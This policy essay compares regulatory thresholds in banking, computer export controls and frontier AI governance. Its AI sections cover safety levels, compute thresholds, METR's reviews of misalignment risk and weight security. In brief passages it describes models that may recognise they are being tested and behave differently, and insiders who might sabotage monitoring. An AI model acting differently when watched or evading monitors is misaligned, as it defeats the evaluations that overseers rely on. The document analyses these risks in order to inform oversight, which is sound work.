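A bank with $40 billion of assets that grows 5% a year reaches $50 billion in about 4.6 years. Silicon Valley Bank had roughly $40 billion at the end of 2014, grew faster than 5% a year, and passed $50 billion in 2017.

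If the boundary also rises by a factor of h each year, the divisor becomes ln(g) − ln(h). If the boundary rises 2% a year, the bank in the example takes 7.7 years to reach it. At 4% the bank takes 23 years, and at 5% it never reaches the boundary.

A fixed threshold becomes outdated only if what it stands for changes. Eight kilograms of plutonium can do as much damage today as in 1977, so economic growth is no reason to revise the significant quantity. A bank's assets in dollars are different because, as Federal Reserve governor Waller (2026) argues in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Christopher J. Waller*, a bank's importance depends on its size relative to the economy. He notes that Bank of America was once the largest bank in the world with $6 billion of assets, which would make it a community bank now.

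### Five ways to move a boundary

| Method | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | The $50 billion line for American banks, changed in 2018 | Elected politicians answer for the choice | Can take many years, and gets mixed up with other bargains |
| Scheduled review | The select agent list, due every two years | Somebody has to look at the evidence | Deadlines slip |
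| Automatic indexing | The US consumer credit exemption, which rises from $73,400 to $76,300 in January 2027 | Predictable, and needs no vote | Carries any mistake in the original number forward |
| Scores relative to the industry | The Basel scores for G-SIBs | Adjusts every year by itself | Misses growth of the whole industry |
| Regulator's discretion | The Fed's power to apply stricter standards to some banks below $250 billion | Can respond to one firm's risks | Hard to predict, and exposes officials to pressure |

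Indexing still requires judgement, since somebody has to choose the index. It also works badly when the indexed quantity is a poor measure of the hazard, because updating the boundary does not make it more relevant.

### From $50 billion to $250 billion

Regional banks complained that the Dodd-Frank Act's $50 billion threshold for bank holding companies put them in the same class as JPMorgan. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold and described the bank's business as low-risk.

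In May 2018 Congress, with votes from both parties, raised the asset threshold for stricter bank standards to $250 billion. Banks with less than $100 billion were immediately exempt from most of the standards. The law let the Fed keep stricter standards for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion where it saw a need, so the new boundary depended partly on size and partly on the Fed's discretion. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the change would slightly increase the chance that a bank in this range would fail.

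The Fed and two other regulators then wrote the four categories of 2019. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's 2026 surcharge proposal sets them out:

| Category | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| I | American G-SIBs |
| II | Banks with $700 billion of assets, or $75 billion of cross-border activity |
| III | Banks with $250 billion of assets, or $75 billion of short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure |
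| IV | Other banks with at least $100 billion of assets |

The regulators relaxed the rules more than the law required. Most Category IV banks, for example, no longer had to meet the liquidity coverage ratio, a rule that makes a bank hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Lael Brainard, then a Fed governor, voted against the new rules because she thought they weakened core protections.

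### Did the change contribute to Silicon Valley Bank's failure?

Silicon Valley Bank's assets roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, to about $211 billion, and this growth made it a Category IV bank. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning when regulators closed the bank.

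The Fed's review, which its vice chair Michael Barr published that April, blamed the bank's managers first, then its supervisors, and then the 2019 rules. The review estimated that under the earlier rules, the bank would have fallen about 9% short of the full liquidity requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. It would also have faced a Fed stress test before 2024, when its first was due under the 2019 rules. The review added that the political push for lighter regulation had made supervisors slower to act.

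Others doubt that the old rules would have saved the bank. Most of its losses, about $15 billion, were on bonds it planned to hold until they matured, and neither set of rules made it subtract those losses from its capital. The Fed's harshest stress scenario for 2022 assumed interest rates would fall. The bank could also have met the liquidity requirement by buying more government bonds, including long-term ones, which would have worsened its interest rate problem. No liquidity rule assumes that customers will try to withdraw most of a bank's deposits in two days.

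Signature and First Republic, which also failed that spring, had no holding companies, so most of the Dodd-Frank standards would not have covered them even with a $50 billion threshold.

The current vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, blames supervision. In Bowman (2026), *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, she says the failure exposed flaws in the earlier supervisory approach, and in Bowman (2026), *Modernizing financial regulation*, she argues that supervisors failed to act on the material risks. There is good evidence for this. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks, and examiners already had the power to require it to fix the problems.

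The 2019 revision probably made Silicon Valley Bank's failure somewhat more likely, but it was not the main cause. Its largest effect may have been on timing, since supervision can fall behind a bank that triples in size in two years, and the new rules gave supervisors fewer early occasions to look closely. Total assets were also a poor guide to the bank's risk, which came from its uninsured deposits and its exposure to interest rates, neither of which the old or new boundaries measured.

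### The Federal Reserve's 2026 proposal for G-SIBs

In March 2026 the Fed proposed to revise method 2, the American surcharge formula whose fixed coefficients let scores drift upwards.

The Fed would make a one-time correction by dividing the coefficients for four of the five categories by 1.2. It chose that factor because method 2 scores grew about 20 percentage points more than method 1 scores between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024. Method 1 measures American banks against the world's other large banks, and the Fed reasons that if those scores hardly moved, the extra growth under method 2 was mostly drift. This is only partly convincing, because the gap shows that American banks kept pace with their rivals but is weak evidence of whether the whole group had become more dangerous to the economy.

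**Indexing.** Each year afterwards, the Fed would adjust all the coefficients for nominal GDP, the value of the economy's output without any correction for inflation. To smooth the changes, it would use three-year averages:

Adjustment in 2028 = average GDP of 2025–2027 ÷ average GDP of 2024–2026

If GDP in the four years were 100, 105, 110 and 115, the adjustment would be 110 ÷ 105, or about 1.048. The Fed would divide the coefficients by that number, and a bank whose activities had grown 4.8% would keep the same score.

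In 2015 the Fed was concerned that, under this idea, falling GDP in a recession would push scores up and force banks to find capital at the worst moment. The new proposal avoids that by leaving the coefficients unchanged when average growth is negative. The adjustment is cumulative, so GDP would have to return to its earlier level before scores fell again.

The proposal replaces the 100-point score bands with narrower ones. A 2023 proposal, which the Fed is rescinding, did the same, raising the surcharge by 0.1 percentage points for every 20 points of score. Under that version, a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets that moved up one band would have to hold another $1 billion of capital, compared with $5 billion under the 100-point bands.

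Banks would report some figures as daily or monthly averages over the year, rather than for a single date as they do now, to make year-end window dressing less useful. The Fed would also set the weight of short-term wholesale funding at about 20% of the total score, its intended share.

The 1.2 factor alone could move a bank into a lower surcharge band. A hypothetical bank might have a score of 650, of which 130 comes from short-term funding. Dividing the other 520 points by 1.2 gives 433, so the total falls to 563. Under today's bands, the surcharge would drop from 3.5% to 3%, which would reduce required capital by $5 billion for a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. Yicai's *美联储鲍曼即将敲定巴塞尔监管方案* (2026) reports that the surcharge changes and the Basel III rules together could free billions of dollars for lending, share buybacks and dividends.

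Waller supports the proposal and would go further. The Fed's other capital proposals index their thresholds to CPI-W, which measures the consumer prices paid by urban wage earners and clerical workers, and the Fed asked for comments on using it for the surcharge too. Waller objects that housing, transport and food make up about half of that index, and that it leaves out the prices of investment goods and technology, which banks finance directly. Under CPI-W indexing, the score of a bank that grew as fast as the economy would also rise, because GDP usually grows faster than prices.

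Using consumer prices would not necessarily be stricter at first. The Fed's alternative would count inflation since 2015, and consumer prices rose by about a third from then to the end of 2024. Banks would get a larger cut immediately and smaller ones later.

The main argument against GDP indexing is that it can lower surcharges while banks expand. Between 2019 and 2024, American GDP rose by about 36% and the combined method 2 score of the eight G-SIBs rose by 18%. With indexing in force, that score would have fallen by about 13%, even though the banks grew faster than their own earlier trend. That result is correct if a bank's importance is purely relative to the economy. But a government that has to rescue a bank over a weekend also needs buyers and staff able to deal with it, and these may not grow in line with GDP.

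The proposal was not yet final in early December. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, reports that Bowman expected a vote on the Basel capital rules that month. She told Congress that the surcharge rule would follow shortly.

The Fed's proposed Basel rules changed a great deal between 2023 and 2024, although the international standard behind them stayed the same. According to EconoTimes, the 2023 version would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16% at the affected bank holding companies, and the 2024 revision by 9% at global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). Banks had campaigned hard against the 2023 version, including with television advertisements.

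### Thresholds for smaller banks

In the same testimony, on December 1, Bowman said that the Fed was preparing to update the fixed dollar thresholds in regulations that it alone controls, and to index them every five years. Some have not changed in four decades, which she argued burdens small banks most. In February, Bowman (2026) had told senators that inflation and growth were bringing small banks under rules meant for much larger ones.

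Adjusting a boundary every five years is easier to administer than adjusting it every year, but the boundary falls behind the index between adjustments. Suppose a boundary starts at $10 billion and the index rises 4% a year. A bank with $9.5 billion of assets that grows at the same rate crosses the boundary after about 16 months. In the fifth year the boundary rises to $12.2 billion and the bank, now at $11.6 billion, drops back below it. The bank would have taken on the higher tier's duties for less than four years, even though its size relative to the index never changed. A regulator could prevent this with a grace period.

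The Fed cannot change thresholds that Congress wrote into law, and it cannot act alone on those it shares with other regulators. Several bills address the statutory thresholds. Banking Dive reports that a package from the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee would index asset thresholds to nominal GDP, and Williams (2026), in *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*, describes a Senate indexing effort. The 2019 categories are also under review. Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reported in October that the Fed planned to let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply.

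*Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026) makes the industry's case. It asks regulators to raise the thresholds to 2026 levels immediately and adjust them automatically after that. It argues that banks are drifting into stricter categories although their risk relative to the banking system has not meaningfully changed. The complaint is fair, but it does not settle whether the 2019 thresholds were right to begin with. The failure of a Category IV bank in 2023 is a reason to ask that before indexing the thresholds.

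### Computers measured in operations per second

A fixed limit becomes outdated much faster when it is based on computing speed. During the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of powerful computers, which can help to design nuclear weapons and break codes. It measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). If computers double in speed every 18 months, a computer with a tenth of the permitted speed will have a successor at the limit in about five years.

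In 1994 the government raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. In October 1995 President Clinton announced a new system, in force from January 1996, that sorted countries into four groups. Close allies could buy almost anything, and countries such as Iran and North Korea almost nothing. The disputes were mostly about the third group, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Above these speeds, an exporter needed a licence:

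| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The separate limits depended on exporters knowing their customers. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. Congress responded in 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group. It also required the president to justify each increase in that figure and wait 180 days before the increase took effect. By 1999 Apple was selling a desktop computer that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, and Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

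Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, criticised the process three times. In 1998 they found that the 1995 decision relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which offered little evidence for its claim that such computers had become impossible to control. They also found that the government had not properly assessed what countries of concern could do with the computers. In 2000 the auditors called the system ineffective, because a buyer could link many unrestricted computers into one powerful cluster. In 2002 they found that the government had not adequately justified the rise to 190,000 MTOPS, because it had not fully analysed the military uses or the effect on national security, which the law required it to do.

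The second criticism was the most damaging, because changing the limit could not address it. In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which multiplies a computer's floating-point speed by a weight that depends on the type of processor. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which many traditional supercomputers use, and 0.3 for ordinary processors. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so a computer with ordinary processors could run at 2.5 trillion floating-point operations per second without a licence.

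The new measure separated specialised machines from common ones better, much as the FAA came closer to measuring the risk it was concerned about when it replaced weight with passenger numbers for small aeroplanes. But the new measure was still based on speed, so its limit also had to be raised as computers got faster. By 2018 the limit was 29 trillion, almost 40 times the original value.

### How much of a change growth explains

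A simple test of a revised boundary is to compare it with where it would be if it had only kept pace with growth. The bank figures below measure growth by nominal GDP, and the computer figures assume that speed doubles every 18 months.

| Revision | Growth alone | Actual or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Line for stricter bank standards, 2010–2018 | $69 billion | $250 billion, or $100 billion if the Fed chose |
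| Computer limit for civilian buyers, 1996–2002 | 112,000 MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS |
| Computer limit for military buyers, 1996–2002 | 32,000 MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS |
| American G-SIB coefficients, 2013–2024 | Divide by 1.7 | Divide by 1.2 |

Growth explains only a small part of the 2018 bank revision. The rest was a decision to relax the standards, which needed evidence that banks between $69 billion and $250 billion were safe enough without them. Congress heard much about what the standards cost those banks, but the one official estimate of the danger weighed against relaxing them. Lobbying is the more likely explanation, although many legislators believed that the original threshold was too low. The higher limit for civilian computers mostly followed the market. The limit for military buyers rose about six times as much as growth would explain, and growth did not justify treating them like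 civilians.

The Fed's G-SIB correction is smaller than growth since 2013 would justify, so it is hard to call it a favor to the banks. The proposed indexing is more generous to them because it would adjust automatically for all future growth.

Evidence of risk most often leads to revision after a disaster, and the revision usually adds duties without moving the boundaries. The anthrax letters led to background checks and eventually Tier 1, and the 737 MAX crashes led to new disclosure rules for manufacturers. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Fed proposed in July 2023 that all banks with more than $100 billion in assets count unrealised losses on some of their bonds against their capital, but it never adopted that version. Public attention faded while the banks that would have paid for the change kept lobbying.

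The government doubled the exemption limit for conotoxins after modelling attacks. Regulators rarely change a limit in response to evidence without an accident, and in this case few people had money at stake.

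## Where tiers based on materials fail for frontier AI

AI companies and governments have borrowed from biosafety and nuclear control. Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels after the biosafety levels, and the European Union sorts AI models by a measured quantity, as nuclear rules sort plutonium by weight. Several public figures have also proposed an IAEA for AI. The older systems work because people can identify the hazardous object, count it and keep it in one place. Doing this is much harder with a frontier model, though easier with the chips used to train it.

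### What AI governance has borrowed

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in September 2023, in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's first version defined the precautions needed at each level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development if it could not put those precautions in place in time.

Anthropic first used the term AI Safety Level (ASL) for both a model and the precautions around it. In October 2024 it limited the term to the precautions and defined separate capability thresholds that trigger them, which resembles the distinction between a biosafety level and a risk group. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define tests one level ahead, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

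Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps ASLs only as a name for the precautions around existing models. For future models, it calls fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" and asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is contained. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still promises "ASL-3 protections" against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. These include classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous requests, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers.

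The WHO gave up fixed biosafety levels for similar reasons, and Anthropic's version has the same drawback. The company acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what a good risk assessment looks like. Anthropic has also stopped adding ASLs, which matters for any proposal to base a licensing system on them.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable and therefore poses "systemic risk". The developer must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that its guidelines on these rules are not legally binding, but that the Commission will base enforcement on them.

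The guidelines, in a copy of the text by the European Commission (2025), include an annex on estimating training compute from either the hardware or the model's architecture. The hardware estimate works like this:

Training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved

For example, 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, perform about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

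The proposal for an IAEA for AI became prominent in May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most advanced projects would eventually need an international authority able to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. That authority would have more power than the IAEA, which cannot stop a state from running a reactor.

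### Finding out what a model can do

A laboratory that orders the tuberculosis bacterium knows what will arrive, and reactor engineers can calculate the radioactive contents of a core from its power. Before a training run, an AI developer knows how much compute and data it will use. It can forecast the model's average error at predicting text fairly well, but it cannot reliably forecast whether the model will be able to plan a cyberattack, so someone has to test for that ability during or after training.

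Anthropic's first policy required a safety margin for this reason. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) to reach a dangerous capability. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support it.

Test results also depend on the tester's effort. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Unlike bacteria, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale.

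One reply is that biosafety has always dealt with unknown hazards. Hospital laboratories open sputum samples without knowing what is in them, and the scientists at Asilomar assigned provisional levels to organisms that did not yet exist. A regulator could likewise assign a provisional tier to a planned training run and revise it as test results come in. This reply is sound, but some duties cannot wait for the results. A developer has to secure its computers before training starts, so the level of security required must depend on a forecast.

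### What METR could and could not establish

Provisional tiers work only if later tests can correct them. The best recent evidence on this comes from METR, which evaluates AI models and reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August report.

In that report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment, meaning AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". According to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the higher rating because it was uncertain.

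In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was "low", mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their October review relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

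Two weeks later METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time with access to a large amount of internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. More access therefore did not settle whether they had crossed it. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Readers cannot judge for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

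A model crosses the policy's main threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation is a plausible cause. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubled progress means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. The second test is hard to apply because Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. More direct measurements are also becoming less useful. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary, the company's best task-based tests are saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them.

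The IAEA can estimate the error in a plant's accounts of its nuclear material and calculate how often inspectors would miss a loss of a given size. METR had no comparable error estimate for misalignment. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control.

A better reply is to place doubtful cases in the stricter tier. Anthropic already does this for chemical and biological weapons, treating its models as if they have crossed a threshold although it has not shown that they have. A regulator could require the same of every developer. This makes the exact boundary less important, though it subjects some harmless models to expensive precautions. It also does not ensure that the precautions work. The August report disclosed a gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company took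 eleven months to notice.

### A unit of compute buys more each year

Capabilities are so hard to measure that legislators have reason to prefer a training-compute threshold such as 10²⁵ FLOP. But while a kilogram of plutonium does not become more dangerous with time, each year developers can train a more capable model with the same amount of compute.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. The estimate is very uncertain, since changing some statistical assumptions can move it by almost a factor of ten. Better training data may explain more of the fall than better algorithms do.

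The table applies the drift formula for fixed boundaries to four estimates of algorithmic progress. It gives the time until a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take only 10²⁵. The first two estimates are among several collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and the last comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute needed | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
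|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, halving every eight months | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a guess from 2025 | 4-fold | 1.7 years |
| Epoch AI's "possibly ten times" | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60-fold | Under 7 months |

MIRI's figure depends on subjective weights and is the least reliable. However, it measures how quickly models trained with less compute catch up with existing ones, which is what matters for a fixed threshold. Even the slowest estimate is fast by regulatory standards. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. If the compute required halves every eight months, matching a 10²⁵ FLOP model from that month would take only about 9 × 10²³ FLOP in December 2026, less than a tenth of the threshold.

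Legislators cannot fix this just by indexing the threshold, because whether it should rise or fall depends on its purpose. They would have to raise it as developers use more compute if they want to single out the most advanced models of the day. But as training becomes more efficient, catching every model that could help someone make a known pathogen would require a lower threshold, so one number cannot serve both purposes for long.

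**The price of use** determines how many people can afford to use a capability, but it does not show how much compute somebody needs to train a new model that has it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. An Epoch AI estimate from September 2026 is about thirteenfold. These figures include the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. After removing both, *The Price of Progress* attributes about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms. If a regulator lowered a training threshold thirteenfold a year instead of 2.8-fold, the threshold would be about 20 times too low after two years.

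Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute is only a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that regulators should use it to pick out models for closer examination, but not to decide by itself which safeguards apply. Developers can estimate compute before training, and a high threshold spares nearly all of them from paperwork. A single number cannot describe what a model is good at. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the group's overall index in September 2026 and was the best at mathematics, but not at software engineering.

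The filter argument holds as long as the most dangerous models are also among the most expensive to train. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps with exceptions, but only once the Commission knows they exist.

### Gaining capability without crossing the threshold

A developer can get a capable model without a large training run of its own through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model acquires some of the stronger model's abilities for much less compute. The AI Act's preamble includes the generation of artificial training data in a model's total training compute, but it does not mention the compute used to train the stronger model. A company that distils a rival's chatbot could therefore stay far below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

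The EU treats **later training** differently depending on who does it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model. If the developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP before release and 2 × 10²⁴ afterwards, the model crosses the threshold. If another company modifies the model, the result normally counts as that company's new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and the company is then responsible only for the modification.

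For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the one-third boundary is 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could use 10²⁴ FLOP to teach the model to find security flaws and reach only a tenth of that boundary. The law firm Freshfields says that a company that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP as the boundary for a systemic-risk model. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third mark.

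**More computation during use** also improves a model's results without further training. Suppose a model finds a working attack in 10% of its attempts, and a program can check whether an attack works. After 30 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 96%. Developers can also let a model reason for longer or run many copies together. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

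Regular retesting is a good way to address all these problems. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Its current policy requires a risk report every three to six months. Retesting on a schedule catches improvements that a training threshold misses, provided that testers give the model as much computation as a determined user would. It works only for developers the regulator knows about, so it misses anyone who quietly modifies a downloaded model.

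### Copies and missing material

Nuclear accounting can detect theft because stealing plutonium reduces the stock. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft.

Copying is also fast. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. A thief with suitable chips can run the weights the same day, so even monthly checks, the IAEA's goal for unirradiated plutonium, would come too late.

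Physical protection transfers much better than accounting. A company can restrict access to the weights, require two people to approve any copy and limit how much data leaves its network. For its highest capability threshold, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to SL4 on the think tank RAND's scale, a level meant to stop most operations by the most capable states.

In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard has to stop. It reasoned that the main danger from models at this level was misuse by large numbers of users, and that few employees could steal the weights. That argument is reasonable for ASL-3, but the select agent programme created its strictest tier largely because of an insider. A licence for more dangerous models would need to require similar protection against insiders.

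### After the weights become public

Protection against theft is irrelevant once a developer publishes a model's weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot has done with several of its Kimi models. A developer can try to reduce the hazard before publishing. For example, it could remove material on cyberattacks from the training data, which might lower the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%.

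A regulator might decide a month later that a score of 80% belongs in the top tier. It could order the company to stop offering the model, if it had jurisdiction, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. After the Dugway accident, investigators could list the laboratories that had received live anthrax and ask them to destroy it. Nobody has such a list for a file that anyone can download and pass on. A user might also restore some of the missing hacking skills with further training, using a tiny fraction of the compute that would make the user responsible for a new model under the EU guidelines.

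A regulator can still control the decision to publish a model's weights, because a single company holds them until then. Publication can't be undone, so the assessment has to come first, and the regulator has good reason to demand more evidence for publishing weights than for offering the same model through a website. But this rule protects a country only if developers of comparable models elsewhere face a similar rule.

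Hardware requirements also limit anyone who wants to run thousands of copies of a public model, but they do not stop a small group that can rent one server.

### Chips as the countable material

The strongest defence of the nuclear analogy applies it to chips instead of models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that advanced chips can be detected and counted, that governments can deny access to them, and that very few companies can make them. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the finest circuits. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would need about 14 megawatts of power, roughly as much as 10,000 American homes.

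The spending is also hard to hide. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

Chips don't disappear or multiply when they change hands, so inspectors could compare a manufacturer's shipments with its customers' records, as they do for plutonium. The sampling methods used for sealed containers also work for chips. If a data centre's records list 10,000 chips but its owner has secretly moved 100 elsewhere, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

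Counting chips does not show what they are used for, because the same chips can train a frontier model, forecast the weather or answer customers' questions. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights during training, so that inspectors can later check the developer's account of the run. This would require chip makers and owners to cooperate, and it would give inspectors some access to information that companies guard closely.

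The amount of work a chip can do also changes. In the year when capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, Epoch AI found that raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity could do almost 1.8 times as much of this work. A regulator that set tiers by the number or speed of chips would have to revise them regularly, as the United States did with its export limits on computers.

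With those revisions, the reply still holds for large training runs. It is weakest for distillation, small modifications and copied weights, which need few chips. Chip controls can therefore help a regulator find the organisations able to build a new frontier model, but they cannot help it track the model afterwards.

### What an IAEA for AI could inspect

Secret training runs are a problem even if chips can be counted, because a government may not declare all its data centres. The IAEA faced the same problem in Iraq and responded by evaluating each state as a whole. An AI agency could do something similar by comparing chip sales, electricity use, satellite images and published research with what a country has declared.

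The IAEA's path analysis is a useful model here. A country that wanted a dangerous AI system could buy chips and train one, rent computing power abroad, steal weights or modify a public model. Buying chips and training a system takes months or years and leaves many traces, so inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing. Stealing weights or modifying a public model may take days and leave almost no traces. State-wide evaluation is therefore still useful for seeking undeclared large projects, but it is of little use against the faster paths.

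The IAEA inspects most thoroughly in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and only lightly in the five that the NPT allows to keep them. The leading AI developers are mostly in the United States and China, which are two of those five and have made no comparable promise about AI. An international AI agency would therefore have to begin with the countries that have the most to lose from inspection.

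Rivals have sometimes accepted inspections when they were mutual. American and Soviet, and later Russian, inspectors visited each other's missile bases for decades under arms control treaties. Those treaties may be a closer precedent than the IAEA for an agreement between the leading AI powers. However, the inspectors were counting missiles, which are much easier to count than copies of a file.

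## Where tiers based on institutions and failures fail for frontier AI

Inspectors cannot count the copies of a model, but they can easily find the companies that build frontier models, because there are so few. This makes banking an obvious precedent, since its regulators put duties on a bank as a whole, whatever it sells. Aviation offers a different precedent, in which manufacturers must work more carefully when a possible failure would be more severe.

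### The case for regulating the developer

Entity-based regulation places legal duties on an AI developer instead of on each of its models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year or plans to this year. The figure is only an illustration.

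They contrast banks with drug makers. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous, so a regulator can approve drugs one at a time. At a bank, a failure of internal controls can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI developer is more like the bank, because it keeps changing its models and the systems around them.

Some risks do not come from any particular model. An employee might sabotage the company's monitoring, or a foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own model. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if a company has a capable agent that lacks knowledge of how to make pathogens and a weaker model that has it.

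Regulating the developer also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, and if each "new" model created a duty, they would be tempted to call everything an update. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a covered company report regularly on the capabilities of everything it is training, storing or deploying, and disclose major decisions between reports. They warn that if dangerous capabilities triggered the rules, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

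A company could try to avoid a stricter tier by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Bank regulators already deal with this by treating firms under common control as one, and the split would be easy to notice in such a small industry.

### California's revenue test

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bases developers' duties on both training compute and company size. According to National Law Review, it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The most demanding duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies meet both thresholds, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident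 that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

The revenue threshold came more from bargaining than from evidence about risk. A California Assembly committee added a $100 million threshold to spare smaller start-ups. Legislators later raised it to $500 million in response to opponents, according to a second California Assembly analysis. They also dropped independent audits and the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation. The state's technology department now recommends changes to the definitions each year, taking account of thresholds in federal law and international standards, as Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains. These changes take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

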